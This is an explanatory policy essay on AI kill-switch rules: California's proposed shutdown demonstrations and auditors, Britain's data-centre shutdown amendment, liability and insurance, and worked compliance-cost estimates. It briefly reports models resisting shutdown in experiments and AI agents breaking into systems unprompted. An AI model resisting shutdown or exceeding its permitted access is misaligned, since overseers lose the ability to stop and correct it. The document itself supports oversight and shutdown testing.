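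According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and the state would use its own power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

### What would count as a demonstration

A written procedure is weak evidence, because it shows only what the company intends to do. A live test would be much better, and an auditor could run one like this:

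1. The auditor tells the company to shut down a model, at a time the staff on duty do not know in advance.
2. The auditor's own program sends the model a short message every minute through each route that customers use, including cloud companies that resell access. It records when each route stops replying.
3. The company shows that tasks already under way have stopped too. The auditor checks this against records held elsewhere, such as a bank's list of payments.
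4. Staff restart the model, and the auditor confirms that it is the approved version with its safeguards on.

The programmer's script that was messaging Claude Fable 5 in June happened to carry out the second step. It received its last reply about four and a half hours after the government's order arrived. Part of that time was probably spent deciding what the order required, so a useful drill would start with a realistic order that managers have to interpret, and time everything that follows.

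Live tests interrupt customers only briefly. Four ten-minute tests a year would take a model offline for 40 minutes in total. A company could run the most disruptive test before release, when nobody depends on the model yet, and later test one region at a time.

Four tests a year can't prove that a switch is reliable, though. A switch that fails on one attempt in ten would still have a 66% chance of passing all four. It would take 29 tests to bring its chance of passing every one below 5%. Auditors could partly compensate by testing parts of the system far more often, for example by cancelling a dummy account's access every day.

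An ordinary drill also doesn't show whether the switch works on a model that resists shutdown, as some have in experiments. The auditor could give a test agent a strong reason to keep working and check whether the switch still stops it.

### What the proposal leaves open

The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a governance blog, criticises California's proposal for leaving the definition of an "emergency" to judgement rather than measurement. It recommends that companies record how they can disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else stops working. Recording this would be a sensible minimum requirement for the state's rules.

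"Refuses to act" also needs a definition. Cruise's executives clearly refused when they declined to ground their robotaxis. OpenAI stopped its own tests after the Hugging Face breach, so the state would have had nothing to order. It is less clear whether a company has refused if it agrees to act and then takes three days. California could solve this by setting a deadline, perhaps one hour for the most serious incidents, and treating a missed deadline as a refusal.

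Waiting for a company to refuse before ordering a shutdown gives the people who know the system best the first chance to stop it. It also makes a politically motivated order harder to issue. But it delays the shutdown when the company misjudges the danger, as OpenAI's staff did in May and again in early July.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

The report recommends that California license the auditors and have the power to revoke the licence of any auditor that lacks independence or expertise. The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Licensing alone would not remove that pressure, but state assignment would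 remove much of it, because an auditor who found that a company's kill switch failed would not lose the next contract.

The report also suggests funding CalCompute, the state's planned public cloud, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The higher price would do little harm if the law fixed how many tests a company must pass, but it would give a company free to choose the number a reason to buy fewer.

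Newsom's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria and application process for independent verification organisations, which would check the switches. If lawmakers passed a testing requirement early in 2027, companies might have to comply before any organisation was licensed to verify the results.

On 7 December, the first day of the new session, California lawmakers introduced several AI bills. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a plan to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at each plant. In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1, which builds on SB 53, and the more aggressive SB 27, which would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research and development.

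Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly and wants to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Anthropic's chief global affairs officer welcomed the report for advancing discussion of independent evaluation and other issues. This is encouraging, but a company can support outside testing and still object to an official's power to switch off its product.

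Congress could block some of California's proposals. The draft bill to pre-empt state AI laws for three years could conflict with the state's proposed testing requirements, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would let states go further. The outline its sponsors published on 19 November includes a power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

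### Reports within 48 hours

SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The November report would cut the 15-day limit to 48 hours.

This would have made little difference to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI went public the day after its staff linked their agents to the break-in. A report on the warning signs in late May would have been more useful, but only if the law had counted them as an incident.

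The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. In his order, Newsom asked for a wider definition that covers loss of control, including the recent cases. With a two-day deadline, many first reports will be incomplete, so the rules should let companies correct them later without penalty.

The report would also extend California's existing whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

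### Suing after the harm

California is also suing. In the same week as the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a lawsuit to hold OpenAI legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out. Suing is an older method that doesn't require a new shutdown power or a licensed auditor. The case may also help settle who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer system without being told to.

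The case can't protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had stopped the tests months before Bonta sued. Its main effect on safety would come from the threat of similar claims, because a company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has more reason to find out whether it can stop them.

Liability could also discourage some companies from running drills, because if a company fails one and later causes harm, the victims' lawyers will want the results. This is a good argument for making drills compulsory, since companies could then no longer avoid a damaging record by not testing.

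### Britain's amendment: drills for data centres

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would treat certain data centres as essential services. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that many operators would have to take security measures, report serious incidents and deal with a regulator. These duties are meant to keep data centres running. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would also require operators to be able to turn them off.

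The text is on Parliament's website as new clause 12, Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the campaign group worked with Sobel on the proposal.

The amendment would allow regulations that let a senior minister, the Secretary of State, order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

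- something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network or system
- the use of an AI system in a data centre caused this or contributed to it
- the result is a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The amendment doesn't require any deaths, so the minister could act earlier than under a rule that counts casualties. But it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A developer could argue that this excludes a model it is still testing, like the experimental model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

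If ministers took the power, they would also have to set four requirements for data centres used for AI:

| Requirement | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The operator can carry out a shutdown order |
| Secure communications | The minister can reach the operator in an emergency |
| Regular emergency exercises | The operator can receive an order safely and carry it out |
| Review before restart | The operator reports the incident and takes steps to prevent another |

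Shutdown exercises are important because engineers design data centres to keep running when the mains supply fails. Batteries and generators take over, so cutting the power from outside may have no effect for hours. An exercise would show whether staff know how to override the backup systems and in what order to shut down the machines.

The amendment does not say how often operators should hold the exercises, or require an outsider to watch them. An operator could satisfy a weak version of the requirement by answering a test call and describing what it would do next. To prevent this, the regulations would need to require a real shutdown of at least part of the building, with an independent observer.

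The restart condition is more specific than anything in the US bill H.R. 9917, but it may apply to the wrong company. A data-centre operator can report what happened and remove a customer, but it can't retrain the customer's model or repair its safeguards. The amendment also doesn't specify who decides whether the operator has done enough.

### A limited route to the High Court

Failing to meet the requirements would be an offence. Regulations could then let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves, including when they reasonably believe an offence is about to happen. Officials would have to give written reasons and tell the company of its right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

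This right applies only when officials step in to enforce the rules. Under the amendment, an operator that obeyed the minister's original order would not have the right and would have to use the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions. It would therefore have a weaker claim to compensation than an operator whose premises officials had closed. Extending the right to cover the original order would fix this.

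The minister would have to explain each shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. This would require more openness than the US government showed with its June order to Anthropic. The amendment's explanatory statement includes no cost estimate for the equipment and exercises.

### Why the British government said no

On 3 June, Parliament's page still listed the amendment as not considered. The Commons debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel's version apparently did not make it into the bill, since by September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones was proposing similar powers in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called the powers a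 "vital safety net".

The British government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a repost of a BBC report, the reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or somebody abroad developed another.

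The government's objection is sound for a model that runs abroad. If agents on servers in Texas attack a British hospital, closing a data centre near London won't stop them. The objection is much weaker when the agents run in Britain. Shutting down their servers might not end the attack for good, but it could give the hospital time to disconnect its systems. The objection also isn't a reason to avoid drills, which would show how much time a shutdown could provide.

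Some in the industry responded, according to ITPro, that a kill switch solves only half the problem because British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A minister could more easily enforce a shutdown order against a domestic supplier, but the shutdown would do just as much damage to the firms that depended on that supplier.

On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection could reveal a faulty kill switch at a foreign developer,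 which Sobel's drills would not, but persuading that developer to admit British inspectors may be difficult.

### Developers or data centres

California can target AI developers because so many are based there. According to Newsom's order, the state has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. A shutdown order to one of them could stop a model for users everywhere, including in Britain. Neither California's approach nor Britain's reaches every copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

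| | California's report | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The developer of a large AI system | The data-centre operator |
| When officials can order a shutdown | In an emergency, when the developer refuses to act | When a minister reasonably believes that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk |
| How the company proves it can comply | A demonstration, with independent verification | Regular emergency exercises |
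| What else goes dark | Every product that relies on the model | Potentially every other service in the building |

The developer can usually act more precisely, since it can stop one model and leave the others running. A data-centre operator may not know which machines are running the AI, because many operators rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. The operator can disconnect a customer's machines if they run only the dangerous system. But if a cloud company has spread the system across machines shared by hundreds of clients, only the cloud company can identify it, and the amendment places no duty on cloud companies as such.

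Sobel's amendment lets the minister stop an AI system without closing the whole data centre, but doesn't require the minister to try that first or to weigh the harm to other users. Closing a large data centre could disrupt essential services, which is one of the dangers the power is supposed to prevent.

If the developer shut down the bank's AI payment assistant, the bank's other systems would keep working. Shutting down the data centre could also take down the bank's customer records and the older payment software it planned to use as a fallback. A drill that tested only the switch would miss this, so the bank should have to take part and show that it can still make payments with the data centre shut down.

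## What compliance would cost: a worked estimate

A company that has to prove it can stop its AI pays for software, reviewers, drills, auditors and a fallback, and it loses income whenever somebody orders a stop. Official estimates cover only parts of this. The US figure of $92,000 a year per firm for trading controls leaves out shutdowns, and the EU's upper estimate of €8,000 a year for human oversight would pay for about seven loan reviews a day. A fuller estimate has six terms:

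Yearly cost = build + review + drills and training + audit + standing fallback + expected downtime

- Build is the cost of the kill switch, logs and monitoring, divided by the number of years the company will use them.
- Review is decisions × share reviewed × hours per review × hourly cost.
- Drills and training are the staff hours spent practising a shutdown and learning to oversee the system.
- Audit is the fee for an outside assessor.
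- Standing fallback is the cost of keeping a replacement ready in a year when nobody needs it.
- Expected downtime is orders per year × days off × daily loss, where the daily loss is whatever the fallback fails to save.

### A bank that makes a million decisions a year

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide a million applications a year for loans, overdrafts and credit limits. If staff review 5% of them, at six minutes each and $60 an hour, the reviews cost $300,000. Reviewing every decision would cost $6 million.

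Those inputs are illustrative, but official wage data give a similar answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Officers* lists median pay in the United States as $36.87 an hour in May 2025. Benefits make up 30% of what private employers spend on staff, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026), so an hour of a loan officer's time costs about $52.67. At that rate, the two review costs fall to $263,000 and $5.27 million.

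Suppose the bank has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing its model for 19 days, the length of time Claude Fable 5 was off in June. If it loses $100,000 on each of those days even with its fallback running, downtime adds an average of $190,000 a year.

| Term | Calculation | What is illustrative | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 4,000 programmer hours at $91.14, over four years | Hours and years | $91,000 |
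| Review | 50,000 decisions, six minutes each, at $52.67 an hour | Share and minutes | $263,000 |
| Drills and training | 40 staff, 25 hours each, at $52.67 an hour | Staff and hours | $53,000 |
| Audit | One outside assessment | All of it | $50,000 |
| Standing fallback | Older software, and staff who can use it | All of it | $200,000 |
| Expected downtime | 0.1 × 19 days × $100,000 | Chance and daily loss | $190,000 |
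| Total | | | $847,000 |

The total is about 85 cents per decision. The programmers' rate comes from California's official analysis of its privacy rules, as reported in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

The audit fee is higher than some earlier estimates because it covers two live tests: shutting the system down and checking whether reviewers catch planted errors. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well AI models can assess compliance, quotes 2021 estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system. An assessor could read the documents in that time, but probably could not also run both tests.

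The one-in-ten chance is a guess, and there is too little experience so far to test it. The June order is the only one issued to any of three large American providers in the four years since ChatGPT's release. That is one order in twelve provider-years, or about 8% a year, but a single event is consistent with any true rate between roughly 0.2% and 46%.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

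| Input | Low | High | Total at low | Total at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed | 1% | 100% | $637,000 | $5.85 million |
| Daily loss after fallback | $10,000 | $1 million | $676,000 | $2.56 million |
| Yearly chance of an order | 1% | 50% | $676,000 | $1.61 million |
| Days off | 3 | 90 | $687,000 | $1.56 million |
| Minutes per review | 2 | 20 | $672,000 | $1.46 million |
| Programmers' hourly rate | $91 | $395 | $847,000 | $1.15 million |
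| Audit fee | $10,000 | $300,000 | $807,000 | $1.10 million |

The share of decisions reviewed affects the total cost far more than any other factor. A regulator that requires "human review" without specifying that share could be imposing a cost of 5 cents per decision or more than $5.

The bank can spend less per error caught by having its reviewers focus on the riskiest decisions. Suppose 1% of its decisions contain a harmful error, half of those errors are in the riskiest 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. Reviewing the riskiest 5% would catch 3,000 errors a year at about $88 each. Reviewing everything else would catch another 3,000 at about $1,670 each, which might be worth paying to catch an error in a mortgage decision but hardly one involving a $50 overdraft.

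The bank may not have a choice under the law. If a regulator required a person to examine every refusal and the bank refused 30% of applicants, review alone would cost $1.58 million.

### A hospital and a frontier developer

A hospital and a frontier developer would spend most of the money on other things. All of the hospital's figures below and most of the developer's are illustrative.

| Term | Bank | Hospital | Frontier developer |
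|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $91,000 | $40,000 | $10 million |
| Review | $263,000 | $100,000 | $19 million |
| Drills and training | $53,000 | $60,000 | $5 million |
| Audit | $50,000 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Standing fallback | $200,000 | $400,000 | $20 million |
| Expected downtime | $190,000 | $95,000 | $53 million |
| Total | $847,000 | $745,000 | $112 million |

The hospital uses an AI tool to sort 100,000 brain scans a year by urgency. Radiologists already read every scan, so the extra review is a three-minute check of the tool's ranking on one scan in ten, at $200 an hour. More than half of the total cost is for standing fallback, which here means extra radiologists who can keep delays short if the tool is switched off.

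Over a 19-day shutdown, the hospital would handle about 5,200 scans. In the earlier example, delays seriously harmed 6 patients in every 1,000 without extra radiologists and 2 in every 1,000 with them. The fallback would therefore spare about 21 patients from serious harm in each shutdown. If the chance of a shutdown is one in ten each year, that averages about two patients a year, at a cost of roughly $190,000 per patient.

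For the developer, downtime is the largest cost. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Suppose a company of that size gets 30% of its revenue from one flagship model, and half of that revenue moves to its other models when an order stops the flagship. The company would lose about $28 million a day, so the same one-in-ten chance of 19 days off would cost it $53 million a year on average. If the order stopped all its models, the figure would be $351 million.

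A developer can't afford to have people check a fixed share of ordinary requests. With a billion requests a day, reviewing 5% at six minutes each would cost $263 million a day, more than Anthropic's revenue. Reviewing one in 100,000, chosen by software that looks for misuse, would cost $19 million a year.

Review can also slow a developer's own research. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Anthropic is considering having people review and approve certain research tasks that its models now do automatically. The formula leaves out the cost of waiting for reviewers, which would be much larger than their pay.

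At an illustrative $5 million a year, audits would cost the developer less than a tenth as much as expected downtime. The real fee would depend on how thorough an audit the regulator required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, defines several levels of assurance. The four ten-minute shutdown tests described earlier would cost the developer at most about $5 million a year in lost sales, and probably much less because subscribers would keep paying.

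An expected cost is also a poor guide to the worst year. After the June order, FutureSearch barely changed its median date for Anthropic's stock-market listing, but moved the late end of its range from May 2027 to April 2028. A bank that budgets $190,000 a year for downtime would likewise face a $1.9 million bill in the year an order came.

### Keeping a fallback ready

Many plans rely on going back to doing the work by hand. The bank would have to make about 2,740 decisions a day this way. The three or so people who review 5% of cases could check about 240 a day between them. If deciding an application from scratch takes 20 minutes, the bank would need 114 people, or 23 if older scoring software can safely handle the simplest 80% of cases. The more of these people it can find at short notice, the more of the $100,000 daily loss it avoids.

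*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes real fallback from fallback that exists only in slide decks and risk registers. A company has real fallback if it has set explicit triggers for handing control back to people, named who can stop the system, drilled the switch to manual work, and had managers watch staff run things safely without the AI. The last condition is the most useful to a regulator, because an inspector can attend and count how many cases the staff complete. It is also the most likely to lapse, since people lose skills they don't practise, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

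The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* recommends that companies set one recovery target for restoring service and another for how soon they can trust the system's outputs. It also recommends keeping versioned models and prompts, and logs that let companies reproduce past decisions. Any weeks a bank spends validating a replacement model therefore count in the formula as days the system is off, unless the bank tested that model beforehand.

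In Britain, this planning may already be compulsory for some firms, because rules for certain sectors and for critical infrastructure require them to prepare for foreseeable risks. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, from NEPIC, an industry group for process manufacturers in north-east England, argues that the June shutdown made the loss of a model a foreseeable risk, so a firm without a plan could face penalties. It also warns that hosting a model in Britain doesn't prevent such a loss, because the company that owns the model can still shut it down from abroad.

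### Who pays, and why small firms pay more per decision

The provider pays to build the switch and have it audited, then recovers what it can through prices. The deployer pays for reviewers, training and fallback. Customers face higher prices and slower decisions, and a rejected applicant may be harmed by an error that nobody reviewed.

Putting a duty on the provider is usually cheaper when one piece of work can serve every customer. A provider that spends $5 million on a tested switch can spread the cost over 100 banks at $50,000 each. If each bank built its own for $300,000, the total would be $30 million. Review is harder to shift to the provider, because the provider doesn't have the applicant's file.

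Governments have begun to charge the largest developers for supervising them. A new Illinois law bars the developers it covers from operating a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee (DLA Piper, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit rules a year later. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audits distinguish it from the laws in California and New York. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed state commission on frontier AI to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with fees, assessments and penalties covering most of it. That is a small sum for companies with billions in revenue, provided the fee rises with company size.

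Small firms spread fixed costs over fewer decisions. The build, drills, audit and standing fallback cost the bank $394,000, or 39 cents per decision. A lender that makes 20,000 decisions a year might manage with a quarter of that, but it would still pay $4.93 per decision. Adding review and downtime at the bank's rates brings the total per decision to $5.38 for the small lender and 85 cents for the bank.

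Small firms also pay more for each hour of work. California's official analysis assumed that a privacy risk assessment takes 120 hours at $56.40, or $6,768. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760.

Lawmakers often use thresholds, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes as a standard way to keep burdensome duties off firms that lack the resources to comply. But a wrongful refusal of credit harms the applicant just as much when the lender is small and exempt. Regulators could instead let small firms share a fallback service, an auditor and a set of planted test cases, which would cut each firm's fixed costs without removing the protection.

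### When everything runs on one model

If the bank uses the same model for lending, fraud checks and customer service, one order stops all three. Suppose each service is worth $100,000 a day. If each model has a one-in-ten chance of an order in a year, the expected loss is $570,000 a year with either one shared model or three separate ones. But the shared model carries a 10% chance of losing $5.7 million in a year, while the chance of losing all three services in the same year is only 0.1% if the models are separate and unrelated. In practice, the average loss with separate models would be below $570,000, because the fallback staff would usually have only one service to cover.

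In *How the New “Kill Switch” Act Demands a New Approach*, the research firm Gartner says disruptions of outside models are likely and advises companies to design systems that can switch suppliers. Gartner sells advice of this kind, but following it can make financial sense. Suppose the bank pays $60,000 a year to keep a second model tested and ready, and this cuts a 19-day outage to two days. The arrangement pays for itself if the yearly chance of an order is above about 3.5%.

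The second supplier has to be independent of the first. A product from another company may run on the same model, and an order aimed at a dangerous ability could cover every model that has it. The bank could run a downloadable model on its own machines, which no provider could switch off. Hugging Face used one when commercial models blocked its investigation. The bank would have to secure and maintain the model itself, and a regulator could still order the bank to stop using it.

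Decoded by Counsel argues in *The Prophylactic Move* that a company needs technical, operational and legal arrangements together, so that it can replace any AI system without rebuilding the product around it. Useful contract terms to agree in advance include access to an older version of the model, prompt notice of an order and the right to leave without a penalty. Refunds are worth much less. If the bank pays $2,000 a day for a model and loses $100,000 a day without it, a full refund covers 2% of the loss.

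### What insurance will cover

A bank ordered to shut down a model loses income while the model is off, and it may also owe compensation to people the AI harmed before the order. Different insurance policies cover these two losses.

Cyber or property insurance may cover the lost income. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform whose failure disrupts a supply chain. Losses from a government order are harder to claim, because property policies often pay only after physical damage, and cyber policies only after an attack or a technical failure. Anthropic's customers had suffered none of these in June. A company relying on this cover should ask the insurer in writing whether it includes an official order against a supplier.

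Insurance for harm to other people is getting narrower. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big I, quotes the definition, which covers a trained system able to create "content or responses". That clearly includes a chatbot but might not include a model that only produces a credit score, so the first disputed claims may depend on whether a number counts as a response.

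Insurers appear keen to use the forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, who has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use them. Carrier Management (2026) reports that nobody will know how widely insurers apply the exclusions until policies come up for renewal, though McMullin expects rapid adoption. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* adds that some insurers go further and exclude any loss that involves AI. All three accounts rely heavily on Lathrop GPM, which works on insurance disputes. Fenwick, another law firm, independently describes a move away from policies that don't mention AI, sometimes towards explicit cover but more often towards exclusions.

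Small businesses are the most likely to be surprised by an AI exclusion in their insurance. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* notes that many owners don't know their policy may contain one. A large bank has staff who read renewal documents, and it can buy a separate AI policy or absorb the loss.

### What companies spend now

Surveys and forecasts suggest that companies are doing more but give little idea of the cost per system. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast spending on AI governance of $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. If companies each spent as much as the example bank, fewer than 600 of them would account for the whole 2026 figure. Either most companies spend far less, or most of the cost is staff time, which a forecast of software sales leaves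 out.

*Organizations are spending almost 40% more time on AI risk YoY* (OneTrust, 2025) bases its estimate on a survey of 1,250 executives. OneTrust sells governance software, and executives' memories of how they spent their time a year ago are not very reliable.

The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 American business leaders in 2026. They could give up to three reasons why AI projects underperform, and the most common was governance or compliance barriers, named by 46%, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*. In the same survey, 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance. The headline of Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026) overstates this finding, because an organisation can pass an audit even if its managers had doubts.

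One public body in a position similar to the bank's has estimated its compliance costs. California's State Controller, which runs the state's payments, estimated that a proposed law on automated decisions would cost it $3.55 million from 2025 to 2028, according to AEI's *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill*. The office would need five to seven security staff at first and three or four later. The total works out to roughly $0.9 million to $1.2 million a year, a little above the bank's $847,000. But an agency that has to do the work has a reason to estimate high, and the proposed law's duties differ from a shutdown requirement.

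Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the time needed for California's risk assessments. Two gave 400 to 580 hours for the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. These figures are a reason to study the question more closely, but they aren't evidence, because no company had done the work. A regulator could get better data by requiring the first firms that comply to record their hours.

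### Setting the cost against the harm

A break-even calculation shows how much harm the controls must prevent to justify their cost, without predicting how much they will prevent. Excluding downtime, the bank's controls cost $657,000 a year. If a serious AI failure would cost the bank and its customers $20 million, the controls pay for themselves by preventing one every 30 years. If the loss were as large as Knight Capital's, preventing one every 700 years would be enough. At $10 million per life, a little less than the figure US agencies typically use, the hospital's $745,000 a year is worth spending if it prevents about one death every 13 years.

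These sums show only how much the controls have to achieve, and there is no defensible figure for how much human review does achieve. In the hiring and lending experiments, reviewers often followed a biased system, so a bank could spend $5 million on reading every file and prevent very little discrimination. Incident databases can't supply the figure because they leave out harms that a reviewer or a limit stopped. A bank could at least plant errors in its reviewers' files, measure how many they catch, and multiply that by the average cost of an error.

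Some harms also have no agreed dollar value. A wrongly refused mortgage harms the applicant beyond the difference in interest, and an Uber driver locked out for a week may miss the rent. Regulators can count such cases and compare the cost of preventing one, but a dollar total would depend mostly on who chose the values.

The gap is widest for frontier models. The developer's $112 million a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by about one in 9,000. Nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten, or how far a kill switch would reduce it, and an analyst can make almost any rule look worthwhile by assuming a larger disaster. The costs are easier to defend as a share of revenue. The $112 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Nearly half of it comes from expected downtime, which a clear restart condition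 would shorten.
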